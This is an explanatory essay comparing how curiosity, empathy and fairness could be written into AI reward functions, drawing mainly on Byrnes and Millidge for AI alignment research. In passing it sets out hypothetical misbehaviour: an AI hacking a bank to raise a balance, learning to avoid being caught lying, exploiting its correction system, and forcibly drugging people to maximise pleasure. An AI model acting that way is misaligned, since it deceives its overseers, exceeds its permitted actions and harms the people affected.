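# Why curiosity is easier to build into AI than empathy or fairness

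## What it means for a human drive to carry over to a machine

Curiosity, empathy and fairness are human motives that AI researchers have either tried to build into machines or expected machines to develop on their own. Researchers have been programming curiosity the longest. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces versions of it back to AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb for "interestingness" to decide where to search next. There is less such work on empathy and fairness, and researchers disagree about whether a machine would ever develop them unless someone designed them in. They mostly argue in terms taken from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

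### Agents, rewards and world models

In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error. The program (the "agent") observes its surroundings, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less, so that it maximises a sum such as

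r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number a little below one. Rewards can be rare: a chess program may get nothing until the game ends. Most agents therefore also learn estimates of how much reward to expect from a given situation, and choose their moves by those estimates. Many have a world model as well, meaning learned predictions of what will happen next if they do this or that. With a world model an agent can try out a plan before acting on it.

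Reinforcement learning theory places almost no limits on the reward function. Barto points out that a well-posed problem needs only a bounded function from situations to numbers, and that the theory doesn't cover where the numbers come from. A designer can reward the agent for winning at chess or for raising a bank balance, and the learning procedure stays the same. So the engineering question in building a human drive into a machine is whether anyone can write a reward function for it.

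Reward in this sense is a signal, not an object. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that would learn in roughly the way the brain does, gives an example in *Social drives 1* (2025). Cheese is not itself a reward for a mouse, but eating it while hungry sets off reward signals in the mouse's brain. Barto likewise puts the scoring inside the animal. The "agent" of the theory corresponds only to the part of the nervous system that learns from reward, and everything else, including the rest of the brain, counts as its environment. Rewards can therefore depend on purely internal events, such as recalling a memory.

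### Drives and goals

A drive is a built-in source of reward that makes something motivating for its own sake. Hunger is the standard example. Nobody has to learn that eating while hungry feels good, and the body's state affects behaviour directly. In a 1971 experiment that Barto recounts, Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than well-fed ones. But rats trained while hungry and then tested when well fed slowed down immediately, before they could learn that the food was now worth less to them.

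By contrast, no one is born wanting to get out of debt. A person has to learn what money and creditors are, and then work out that owing less will lead to things they already want, such as a flat of their own or an end to threatening letters. A goal is instrumental when the agent pursues it as a means to something else. If paying off the loan no longer led to any of those things, a purely instrumental wish to pay it off would disappear.

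Learned goals don't always stay instrumental, though, so whether a motive is built in is a separate question from whether the agent holds it for its own sake. Byrnes uses "desire" for a concept in the world model, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward and has therefore come to seem good in itself. Someone who has struggled with money for years may well want to be free of debt for its own sake. That wish would still differ from hunger, because its content is learned and because, on Byrnes's account, it lasts only while it keeps predicting reward.

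Psychologists ran into the first of these questions over curiosity in the middle of the twentieth century. Clark Hull's influential theory traced all behaviour to a few bodily needs, or to things that an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. On that theory exploration ought to be a learned by-product of hunger, thirst and the rest. The evidence that Barto collects went the other way:

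- Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and would cross electrified grids to reach one.
- Rhesus monkeys spent hours learning to unlatch a mechanical puzzle with no food or water on offer.
- Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to learn that exploring pays.
- A learned reward loses its pull unless the original reward accompanies it from time to time, whereas the chance to explore kept its pull without any such support.

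Most psychologists concluded that curiosity is as basic as hunger, but it is an odd drive. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration meets no bodily deficit and has no clear moment of satisfaction. He added that an animal may find it rewarding when the urge to explore increases, whereas hunger is relieved when the urge decreases. In AI, "drive" means a built-in reward, without the bodily deficit.

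AI researchers call the reward for curiosity an intrinsic reward. The agent computes it internally, in addition to any reward it gets for the task. A maze-running program might get a hundred points for reaching the exit and, as intrinsic reward, a point or two for each corridor that differed from its predictions. Barto doubts that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is sharp in animals. He sees a continuum from rewards that bear directly on survival, like the reward for eating, to rewards whose benefits are delayed and uncertain, like the reward for play. The line is usually easier to draw in a machine, since the designer knows which points come from the task.

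### What curiosity, empathy and fairness need as inputs

In its simplest form a curiosity drive pays the agent for its prediction error, the gap between what it predicted and what it then observed:

reward = distance between prediction and next observation

Suppose a robot predicts that the room behind a door is at 20 degrees, goes in and measures 26. It receives a reward of 6, the size of its error. The next day it predicts 26, measures 26 and receives nothing, so it has more to gain from trying another door. The rule needs two inputs, the agent's prediction and its next observation. Any agent with a world model already has both, and the programmer knows where in the program to find them. The rule isn't specific to rooms or temperatures, so the same line of code would work in a submarine. Later formulas are more selective about which errors they reward, but they are still based on prediction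 error.

Barto warns against a common confusion between curiosity and the error correction used by nearly every program that learns to predict. A language model in the first stage of its training adjusts after each wrongly guessed word, but it does not choose which text comes next. A curious agent is rewarded for its errors, so it learns to go where its predictions fail. This requires little extra machinery. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published curiosity methods of this kind in 1991, observed that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning is enough and that, in words Barto quotes, "there is no need for devising a separate system."

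Empathy looks almost as short on paper:

reward = own reward + weight × how the other person feels

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes building in kindness as a motivation to maximise the reward of others. The difficulty is working out what that reward is. A robot's camera records a face and a posture, from which the robot has to infer that somebody is there and that she is miserable. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) faced this problem with Empathic DQN, a learning program that combines the value of a situation for itself with an estimate of its value for other agents nearby. The program has no access to the other agents' rewards, so Bussmann and colleagues assumed that some kinds of reward, such as the penalty for physical harm, are much the same for everyone, which is reasonable for a burn or a blow but not for an insult.

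Human sympathy seems to need still more. The "Sympathy Reward" that Byrnes describes is pleasure when a friend or an admired person seems to feel good, and displeasure when they seem to feel bad. It depends on how the other person appears to feel, so a friend who hides her misery well will not set it off. On his account, the observer must also register the other as a person and as a friend, since the reward reverses for an enemy. Its strength varies with how much the other person matters to the observer. No sensor could supply any of these four inputs as a number.

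Empathy here means being moved by another person's feelings, not just recognising them correctly. Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, imagines a woman who uses her great skill at taking another person's perspective to capture and torture him, which nobody would call empathy. Beren Millidge disagrees with Byrnes about where empathy comes from but makes the same distinction. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he writes that an ideal reward-maximiser could simulate a person's mind perfectly and feel nothing at that person's distress.

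For fairness, the plainest version is inequity aversion, a dislike of getting less, or more, than others get:

reward = own share − penalty × gap between own share and the other's

Suppose an agent gains one point for each coin it keeps and loses one point for each coin of difference between its share and the other player's. If it keeps seven coins out of ten, it scores 7 − 4 = 3, and if it splits them evenly, it scores 5. The score depends on the two shares, and in a computer game the designer can give the agent both numbers. Dividing housework between two people is harder, because someone first has to decide whether to measure a share by hours or unpleasantness, and whether last month counts.

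Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, separates reward functions that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world from those that depend on what is going on inside the agent. Curiosity is his textbook case of the second kind. He puts the human social drives in the same class, because they respond to what a person is thinking about other people. Prediction error, the quantity used for curiosity, is easy to find because the programmer decided where to put it, while the agent's belief that a friend is sad is harder to find because it is stored wherever learning happened to put it.

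### Three senses of carrying over

Someone who says that a machine would be curious or kind may mean any of three things. Soares (2023) makes a similar division for curiosity in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

The weakest claim is that the machine does what the drive leads people to do. For curiosity, it investigates anomalies and runs experiments. For empathy or fairness, it comforts people or shares things out evenly. It may do these things as a means to some other goal, like an engineer who reads a dull safety code from cover to cover because the bridge has to stand up.

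A different claim is that the mechanism carries over, meaning the machine has the same type of reward function as a human. Such a function might reward prediction error, for example, or another's happiness.

The strongest claim is that the agent values finding things out, or helping, for its own sake, and would continue even when doing so served no other purpose it had.

Behaviour can appear without a reward mechanism or a value, as with the engineer. Less obviously, a reward mechanism and a value can conflict. Byrnes gives a good human example. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to get addicted. Taking it would trigger a reward, but their learned values count taking it as bad, and they act on those values. Some people with an opioid addiction go further and take naltrexone, which in effect changes their reward function to match their values. A machine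 with a curiosity bonus could in principle come to treat the bonus as a distraction from its learned values.

Conversely, a machine can value something without a built-in drive behind it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Byrnes expects a desire to fade when it stops predicting reward, but he is describing a system that keeps learning. A model whose training has ended could keep the value indefinitely.

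Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish having a drive from approving of it. People enjoy satisfying their curiosity, and most approve of that enjoyment. They even warm to a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container in the rubbish, because it looks curious. The enjoyment, approval and warmth all require mental machinery beyond the impulse to investigate, and a machine might have only the impulse.

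The three claims need different evidence. A record of what a machine did supports a claim about its behaviour and little more. Source code can show whether a designer put in a reward for prediction error. It is much harder to establish that a machine values something for its own sake. Researchers can remove every other reward and see whether the behaviour persists, much as the animal psychologists did with exploration, but a leftover habit would also persist for a while.

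Three views dominate the debate, though they often concern different senses of the question. Byrnes holds that curiosity is comparatively simple to build in, while human social drives depend on particular evolved circuits that researchers would first have to reverse-engineer. Millidge holds that empathy arises by default in an agent that learns to predict reward from a general-purpose world model. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligent AI would most likely get the benefits of curiosity, and of most other human motives, by calculating what serves its goals, without valuing any of these motives for their own sake.

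Byrnes writes mostly about mechanism. Millidge writes about what an agent ends up valuing, and claims that it can come to care about others even if its reward function is purely selfish. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could show the behaviour but doubt that it would hold the value behind it. A program that explores well because of a curiosity bonus is therefore good evidence for half of what Byrnes says, and Yudkowsky and Soares can accept it without changing their minds. The most direct disagreement is between Byrnes and Millidge, over whether an agent with a selfish reward function would still be moved by other people's feelings once it had learned that those feelings bring it no reward.

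## The view that curiosity carries over and social drives do not

Byrnes bases his side of that disagreement on how he thinks the brain is organised. He asks which of the brain's rewards engineers would have to copy for an AI built on the same plan to be intelligent.

### A brain in two parts

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. On his account it learns from scratch, so its outputs early in life are more or less random, such as an aimless twitch, and become useful only as experience adjusts its connections. Artificial neural networks usually start out the same way, with random numbers.

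The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains fixed instructions from the genome, many of them mundane. When the body is cold, it produces goosebumps. When the body is short of food, it creates hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding something to eat, and reduces fertility. Because it supplies the rewards, it also largely determines what the Learning Subsystem learns to do. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may learn in much the same way, but the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes traces all human desires, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the Steering Subsystem's rewards.

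The visual cortex and the brainstem both process what the eyes see, and Byrnes thinks they have to. A dark shape that grows in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice seem to have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from it. The visual cortex may also learn to represent such shapes. But because it learns from scratch, the genome can't specify which neurons will do this or wire them to the brainstem circuit, so the brainstem needs its own crude detector.

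The scheme sounds like the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a mammalian and then a human layer grew on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of the cortex. He thinks both subsystems are ancient and the learning part has grown most in the cleverest animals. The telencephalon, which roughly matches the learning part, makes up 22 per cent of the brain in frogs, 51 per cent in chickens, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans. Those figures suggest that flexible intelligence needs a large learning system, but they don't show that the system starts out blank. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine essay in Asterisk, enthusiastically endorses Byrnes's division but doesn't test it.

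### Three categories of drive

Engineers who had copied the Learning Subsystem would still have to decide what to reward. Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three categories.

| Category | Examples | Do people have them? | Does Byrnes expect them in future AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity; perhaps a pull towards faces and speech | Yes | Yes |
| B. The rest of the human set | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, disgust, hunger, fear of spiders | Mostly | Only if someone works out the mechanism and persuades developers to use it |
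| C. Anything else a programmer invents | Raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | No | Yes |

Category A by definition includes whatever general intelligence needs. Whether it needs curiosity is an empirical question, and Byrnes lists curiosity with a question mark. His reasons for including it are that it seems essential to good performance in machine learning and that people appear to be born with it. He suspects that an AI would also need a drive to attend to people and their language, because curiosity alone might lead it to focus on the shapes of clouds. This second drive would be easy to build, since it requires only a program that can usually tell speech from other noises, and such programs already exist. A drive that concerns people can therefore be simple if a crude detector is good enough.

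Byrnes puts social drives in category B because, he argues, people with very different social drives, including sociopaths, can all be highly intelligent. He also separates understanding ethics from caring about it. Suppose someone says you ought to put pebbles in your ears, and when you ask why, they answer that your ears have no pebbles in them and really should. You would just ask why again. An explanation of why you ought to do something has to end in something that already motivates you, and Byrnes thinks that in ethics this role belongs to drives such as sympathy and the sense of fairness. An AI without any of these drives could understand justice well enough to pass an exam on it without wanting to be just, although it might still act fairly to win allies.

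Category C matters because engineers have to put something in the reward function. Byrnes expects that a researcher building an AI to increase a bank balance would simply reward it for the balance. This would work well until the AI became capable enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website. Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscience writer and AI developer with a similar two-part picture of the brain, is less worried, since a cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Engineers will add rewards as soon as they want the machine to do something, and the easiest rewards to write are often ones no animal has ever had.

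### Simplicity, necessity and incentive

Three different arguments support Byrnes's contrast between curiosity and the social drives, and it is easy to run them together.

The most familiar argument for this view is simplicity. A programmer can write a curiosity reward in a line or two, using quantities that the program already computes, and nobody can yet do the same for sympathy. If that is right, curiosity is easy to add, but it doesn't follow that an AI needs it or that anyone will add it. A reward for pointing the camera at red objects would be just as short, and no one expects future AIs to have one. Social drives can also be short to write when the program has the inputs. Inequity aversion took only one line in the coin game because the game supplied both players' shares as numbers. The argument from simplicity therefore depends on the grounding problem, which is the difficulty of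 tying a fixed reward rule to a concept that the agent learns for itself and stores without a label.

The argument from necessity starts with a learner that knows nothing. It can't reason that exploration would help it, because it doesn't yet know that there is anything to find. Something has to push it towards experiences it can learn from, and Byrnes thinks that takes a curiosity drive, at least early in training. Kindness isn't needed in this way, because a learner can discover how levers, languages and people work without caring how anyone feels.

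If this argument is sound, every successful AI of the kind he describes will have some form of curiosity, whether or not its developers want it. But curiosity could be necessary and still be hard to build. On his view, the learning algorithm of the cortex is equally necessary, and nobody has fully worked it out. The argument also doesn't show that an AI will lack kindness, only that it could succeed without it. And the argument is weaker for a system that starts with a large stock of human knowledge.

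Developers have an incentive to build AI that does impressive things, because impressive results bring publications, jobs and grants. Byrnes therefore expects them to reverse-engineer the Learning Subsystem, add the drives it needs to work, and put off the social drives until they have a powerful AI running. By then they might have little time to add them. Neuroscientists have similar priorities, since by his estimate they put orders of magnitude more effort into how the cortex models the world than into the circuits behind social instincts.

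This argument would hold even if empathy were easy to program, as long as empathy added nothing to performance, so it can't show that empathy is difficult to build. The argument could also stop holding if customers or governments changed what they demanded. For example, a company selling an AI tutor has a reason to make the tutor patient with children. But the company could satisfy its customers by making the tutor behave patiently, without building in any drive.

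The arguments from simplicity and necessity could each be refuted without refuting the other. A sympathy reward that worked in twenty lines of code would refute the argument from simplicity but not the one from necessity. An AI that started with no knowledge and reached general intelligence without a reward for exploring would refute the argument from necessity, although curiosity would still be easy to program.

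### The grounding problem

Suppose a programmer wants a robot to find it unpleasant when a friend is sad, and has to write the reward function before the robot has learned anything.

Curiosity would be easy to build because its two inputs have fixed places in the program. Training will change what the robot predicts, from blobs of colour to its owner's habits, but the predictions will stay in the same variable.

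There is no variable for "my friend is sad". On the first day the robot's world model contains nothing that the rule could refer to, because the robot has not yet learned what a friend is. A year later it does contain something: a pattern of activity spread over thousands of numbers, with nothing to distinguish it from the pattern for "the kettle is on". In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes pictures the whole of a person's knowledge as entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". If the programmer trained the same robot again from different random numbers, the pattern for a sad friend would probably turn up somewhere else. So the programmer can't fill in the blank in

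reward = −1 × activity of ______

at the time of writing the rule.

The obvious solutions each have a problem. Training a second network to find the pattern requires examples labelled with whether the friend really was sad, and producing those labels is the original problem. A hand-written detector for tears would respond to someone chopping onions and miss a friend who had received bad news by post. The programmer could instead ignore feelings and reward kind behaviour, but in *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes objects that a penalty for lying looks exactly like a penalty for getting caught lying, and he expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

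In Byrnes's scheme, curiosity and the social drives both reward something inside the agent. Two robots might behave identically at a friend's bedside though only one had noticed that she was in pain, and a sympathy rule should penalise only that one. A curiosity rule should likewise distinguish a robot that expected a door to be locked from one that didn't, even if both pulled the handle. But the programmer can find the quantity that a curiosity rule depends on more easily than the one that a sympathy rule depends on.

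This account of the brain depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. According to Byrnes, most evolutionary psychologists disagree and think the genome builds in some of our concepts. If they are right, human brains may have a place reserved for "friend" from the start. That would weaken his neuroscience but give AI developers little help, because their networks do start from random numbers and they have no ready-made concept of a friend to copy across. Developers do have one option that evolution lacked. The grounding problem only stops them from locating a concept in advance, so they can let a network learn first, look inside it for the concept they want, and then attach the reward.

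### How the human brain might solve it

People do mind when their friends are sad, so if Byrnes is right about the cortex, the brain must have some solution. Geese offer a simpler case. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and follows it from then on. In nature that object is almost always its mother, but goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes. Byrnes suggests, as an exercise rather than a finding about geese, that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like. Whenever the detector fires, a small circuit learns whatever the gosling is looking at, and it later sends a signal if the same sight recurs. The circuit stops learning after the critical hours. The sight it responds to is learned, but its signal always travels along the same nerve line, so the genome can attach a fixed reward to that line.

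Byrnes thinks that human sympathy uses the same mechanism as the gosling, but with several detectors. People's innate detectors respond to faces, voices, touch and a human way of walking. Like the gosling's, they are crude and pick up simple shapes and movements. They all switch on one signal in the Steering Subsystem that means roughly "I am thinking about a person". As in the gosling, a learning circuit trains on these occasions until the thought of a person is enough to switch the signal on.

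Without that learned step, the drive would stop working whenever the detectors stopped responding. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a large spider. If the brain's penalty depended only on having the spider in view, the person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would soon learn to do so. Sympathy for a friend would likewise end when the friend left the room. Because the learned signal feeds into the reward function, just believing that a friend is in trouble can be unpleasant.

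The learning circuit also has to train on the right thoughts. If a spider appears while someone is planning dinner, the circuit could learn to trigger alarm at the thought of dinner. Byrnes proposes that a reflex prevents this by pulling attention to the spider before the circuit learns, and that a similar reflex pulls attention to people.

So far the brain has registered that someone is there but not how she feels. Byrnes's proposal for feelings is ingenious and less certain. It runs as follows:

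1. When you are under stress, the Steering Subsystem can measure the stress in your body directly. You also have a learned concept of feeling stressed, and a learning circuit comes to predict the bodily state from the concept. This is trivial as long as it concerns only you.
2. Your colleague Zoe walks in with her jaw clenched. The signal for thinking about a person comes on, and for a fraction of a second your brain stops attending to your own body.
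3. Any concept of a feeling that is active at that moment therefore comes from what you see and know of Zoe. She looks stressed, so the concept of stress becomes active.
4. The learning circuit responds to the concept just as it would if you were the one under stress. Since the signal for thinking about a person is on, a fixed rule can treat the result as information about her.

The circuit needs a bodily measurement to train on, but you don't have to imagine yourself in Zoe's position. Byrnes thinks the method works only for feelings because the Steering Subsystem can measure pain, pleasure and arousal in your own body, but has no measurement corresponding to a saxophone. He concludes that innate social reactions can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not directly to what they see or think.

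### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Once the brain has a signal for how the other person seems to feel, the rest of the circuit is short. Leaving out some complications, Byrnes's hypothesis amounts to

reward = friend or enemy × importance × how the other person seems to feel

where the first term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Suppose a good friend counts as +1, the encounter has an importance of 2 and she seems to feel −3. The result is −6, and her misery is unpleasant for you. For an enemy the first term is −1 and the result is +6, which is spite. Importance depends on how much seems to be at stake. You might like your neighbour and your boss equally well and still react more strongly to the boss's mood.

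This formula is only slightly longer than the one for curiosity, but each term on the right-hand side needs a separate mechanism to provide its value.

The circuit produces Sympathy Reward when it responds to a friend's feelings in general. The same circuit also produces Approval Reward, with no extra parts. The detectors fire especially strongly when someone turns to face you, makes eye contact or calls your name, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that if Zoe seems to feel good while the two of you are paying attention to each other, you feel good too. Over many such meetings, you learn to want her to like you and what you do. Imagining her approval brings a fainter version of the reward, and he thinks people do this so often that it turns into pride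 in being a certain sort of person.

In everyday experience, the most compassionate people aren't necessarily those who care most about being liked. Byrnes argues that the same circuit can still produce both traits, because the strength of each depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who hardly reacts to a stranger across the street but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. Someone who notices everybody but avoids eye contact because it is overwhelming will learn more compassion and less desire for approval. Byrnes tentatively uses this to explain why many autistic people seem to care relatively little about being admired while feeling ordinary compassion.

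Byrnes offers much less on fairness. Approval Reward could make people follow whichever norm their friends admire, whether that is fair shares or ruthlessness. He once treated envy, the dislike of others getting more, as a social instinct, but now doubts that it is one. A child who sees another child with juice may be frustrated because it reminds her of the juice she can't have, and an empty shelf in the shop could frustrate her in the same way. If he is right, part of what looks like inequity aversion may not require a social drive, though a dislike of getting more than others would still need explaining.

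Byrnes considers the grounding problem, the innate detectors and the learning circuits that extend them to be solid. He feels "pretty good" about the roles he gives to attention and to reading other people's feelings, but he calls the sympathy circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where in the brain the friend-or-enemy signal is, and he can only guess where the signal for thinking about a person is. One way to look for that signal would be to find the brainstem's face detector and test the areas that receive its output. Until someone does, the theory rests largely on its fit with everyday experience and on Byrnes's inability to think of another mechanism that this kind of brain could use.

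### Putting social drives into an AI

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that researchers have built a powerful but callous brain-like AI and ask him what reward function to give it. He considers adapting Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He thinks social drives will be absent unless someone deliberately builds them, and that such an attempt might succeed. This is a milder position than saying that social drives don't carry over.

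The AI would need concepts of human emotions, with labels that its reward function could use. One possibility is to give it human-like emotions of its own, so that it could label the concepts as people do in Byrnes's theory. Byrnes leans towards having the AI watch a lot of video and then having programmers search its network for the emotion concepts it has formed, which evolution could not do. He sees little hope in writing the concepts by hand, because the AI would still have to learn the hard part, which is how an emotion such as sadness relates to faces, voices and situations. A detailed model of human emotions would help with any of these methods, but none exists.

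After the concepts are labelled, a system could keep correcting the AI's reactions, but it would also keep training the AI on the system's own mistakes, which the AI could learn to exploit. If the corrections stopped, the old reactions might fit badly with what the AI learned later. Byrnes finds both outcomes hard to accept and has no neat solution.

The AI would also have to apply its emotion concepts when it noticed a person, and the resulting thoughts would have to trigger reward. Designers would have some advantages over evolution here. They could set the friend-or-enemy term permanently to "friend" and so leave out spite, although an AI that read other people's emotions through its own might then misread spiteful people. They could also choose whose approval the AI wanted. Video might be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would need live conversation, because people in a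 video don't react to the AI.

Even a faithful copy of the human drives might not produce kind behaviour. Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering unpleasant. People can end that unpleasantness by helping, but Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that they can also look away, or decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter. He also fears that a very powerful AI that wanted above all for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone down and put them on a heroin drip. He hopes that Approval Reward would counteract this, because it leads people to respect one another's wishes and to take pride in following norms. The two drives would have to be balanced, and nobody knows the right settings.

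Byrnes's most unusual suggestion is to build honesty from a drive that isn't social, an aversion to confusion together with delight in understanding. In the terms used for curiosity, this is closer to a reward for learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls with experience, than to a reward for error itself. Suppose the AI sees someone patiently clear up a muddle. It finds the result exciting and comes to admire the person. Approval Reward then makes it want to be the kind of agent that such a person would admire, and it begins to take pride in being clear and truthful with others. Byrnes prefers this to having the AI directly seek the approval of someone who values honesty. He expects that method to go wrong because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest and wins the same approval.

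If this worked, a relative of curiosity would help to produce a social virtue, but only in an AI that already had Approval Reward. Nobody has tested the idea, and Byrnes bases it partly on introspection about his own scruples over honesty. He suspects that some kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others also contributes, but says he is hazy about the details. He calls the overall scheme convoluted and says of the truth-seeking AI he hopes to get from it, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he likes the alternatives even less. One of his worries is that human honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a sufficiently powerful AI would not face. He tentatively thinks that pride in honesty can survive without that chance, but only if designers set up the drives correctly.

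## The view that empathy comes with general learning

Beren Millidge thinks an AI might need no special circuit for empathy, because concern for others could arise as a side effect when the AI learns to predict its own rewards. He doubts that empathy had to evolve as a way for animals to get help in return for helping, which is the usual evolutionary explanation. He thinks evolution has often had to reduce empathy, for instance towards rivals.

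### From your own burnt hand to someone else's

Suppose a girl touches a hot pan. The argument in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* would then run as follows:

1. The burn sets off a penalty in her brain. The penalty is a crude signal, perhaps a single number, while her world model represents the scene in great detail, including the kitchen, the pan, the heat and her hand.
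2. Her brain has to learn which details go with the penalty. She can't try every pan in every kitchen, so she learns a general rule for estimating reward from whatever her world model represents. Millidge calls this rule a learnt reward model. She also needs it for planning, because she has to judge an imagined action, such as reaching across the stove, before she tries it.
3. Later her brother touches the pan. Her world model represents this with many of the same features, because heat and pain work in much the same way whoever's hand it is.
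4. Her reward model receives a familiar pattern and predicts something bad. She finds her brother's burn unpleasant, although her own hand is fine.

A tiny numerical version shows how this could happen. Let a real burn cost 10 points, and let the reward model add up two numbers, one for "a hand is burning" and one for "the hand is mine". If the girl has only ever experienced her own burns, the two features have always appeared together, and a simple learner will split the blame equally:

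own burn = −5 − 5 = −10

brother's burn = −5 + 0 = −5

She is half as upset by his burn as by her own, and nothing in her reward function told her to care about him.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A world model could in principle keep her burns and other people's burns entirely separate, but Millidge points out that it would then have to learn and store every concept twice. He explains mirror neurons in the same way. These brain cells fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it. To him, a cell that responds to grasping by any animal seems no stranger than a cell that responds to a cup in any location.

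If Millidge is right, empathy should be stronger the more another person or animal resembles us. He thinks this fits the evidence that people empathise more with their own group and with species closely related to humans. The argument applies only to agents that have to estimate reward, because a planner that could look up the true reward for any imagined situation would have no estimate to get wrong.

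Millidge expects many advanced AIs to rely on such estimates, so he thinks they could develop some empathy for humans. Training them on human text and giving them human tasks would help, but a program that runs in a data centre and can be copied has little in common with a person who can get burnt. A commenter on his essay worried that, because such an AI shares none of our physiology, it would have a reason to model humans and itself with separate circuits.

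### When the expected penalty never comes

Byrnes objects that the girl's brain will correct this mistake. Each time her brother burns himself, her reward model predicts a penalty that she doesn't get. Learning corrects wrong predictions, and in the numerical example the only pair of values that fits both kinds of burn is 0 for "a hand is burning" and −10 for "the hand is mine". With those values, the model still predicts a penalty of 10 when she burns herself but none when her brother does.

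In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes compares the difference between your own experiences and other people's to the difference between tofu and feta. The two foods look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, so a child who loves tofu may expect to love feta. She learns the difference after one bite, or perhaps just from being told that it isn't tofu. No adult likes feta because they like tofu. Byrnes thinks it is just as easy to tell eating tofu from watching a friend eat it, since only eating it leaves you full. He allows that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one.

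He also accepts that some of the overlap lasts, so thinking about Ahmed's happiness will keep using some of the neurons involved in your own. But the girl can feel differently about the two burns while using one shared concept of burning, as long as she has a way of registering whose hand it is. Millidge's point about efficiency therefore explains why the representations overlap, but it doesn't explain why the feelings would overlap too.

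Learning might not correct the error completely. Many learning programs use regularisation, which penalises large numbers inside the model and so discourages it from drawing sharp distinctions. In the example, suppose both kinds of burn are equally common and the penalty is a tenth of the square of each number. The girl would end up with about −9.2 for her own burn and −0.8 for her brother's, and more learning wouldn't bring the second number to zero. Byrnes mentioned regularisation in the discussion under Millidge's essay but didn't know how it would work. He observes elsewhere that people endure torture and upend their lives out of empathy, and such a faint response wouldn't explain much of that.

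Millidge replied in the same discussion that people do lose much of their empathy with age and repeated exposure. Byrnes agreed that someone who saw people punched in the stomach every day might stop cringing. But he suspected that they would mostly be learning to direct their attention elsewhere, because empathy is unpleasant.

Byrnes still cringes a little when he sees such a punch. He explains that tensing your stomach takes almost no effort and sometimes prevents an injury, so one useful reaction is worth fifty false alarms, and the brain should be slow to unlearn it. Changing your plans to help a stranger is a bigger sacrifice. Millidge also separates the two reactions, attributing the wince to a system that predicts bodily reflexes and the wish to help to the reward model. Even if general learning left people with a lasting wince, it might not make them care about the person being hurt.

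Research on rats suggests that an animal can respond to another's distress without helping. Stanford University describes work by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and Daniela Kaufer in which rats watched another rat in a trap. A trapped stranger activated brain areas associated with empathy, but the rats didn't rescue it. They did rescue rats of a familiar kind, and only those rats also triggered a rush of activity in the watching rats' nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system.

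### When other people's welfare does affect your own

Byrnes assumes that the brother's burn brings the girl no penalty. In a real family, he might cry all evening and keep their parents too busy to make dinner. If other people's misery regularly makes her own life worse, her prediction is correct and she has no reason to unlearn it.

Matthew Barnett developed a version of this idea in the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*. He argued that people in a well-run society learn that they rarely gain by hurting others, and come to hold this as a moral principle rather than as practical advice. That would explain why they don't start hurting each other as soon as circumstances change.

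Byrnes replied that people don't treat other useful habits this way. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, but nobody thinks it's immoral to go without one, and anyone will stop using one if the book is too fragile. Barnett answered that only some useful rules become moral ones, perhaps because a person who thinks stealing is really wrong is easier to trust. Byrnes thinks people moralise such rules because they have an innate drive to be liked and admired, so on his account, the explanation still needs a social drive.

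Some experimental evidence suggests that concern for another person can continue after the rewards stop, which counts against the idea that such feelings disappear promptly. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, who could learn to associate another person's happiness with winning money. They came to care more about that person. According to USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California college where the researchers work, the effect was subtle but persisted without further rewards. But the participants were adults with whatever social drives evolution gives people, so the experiments can't show that a purely selfish learner would react the same way.

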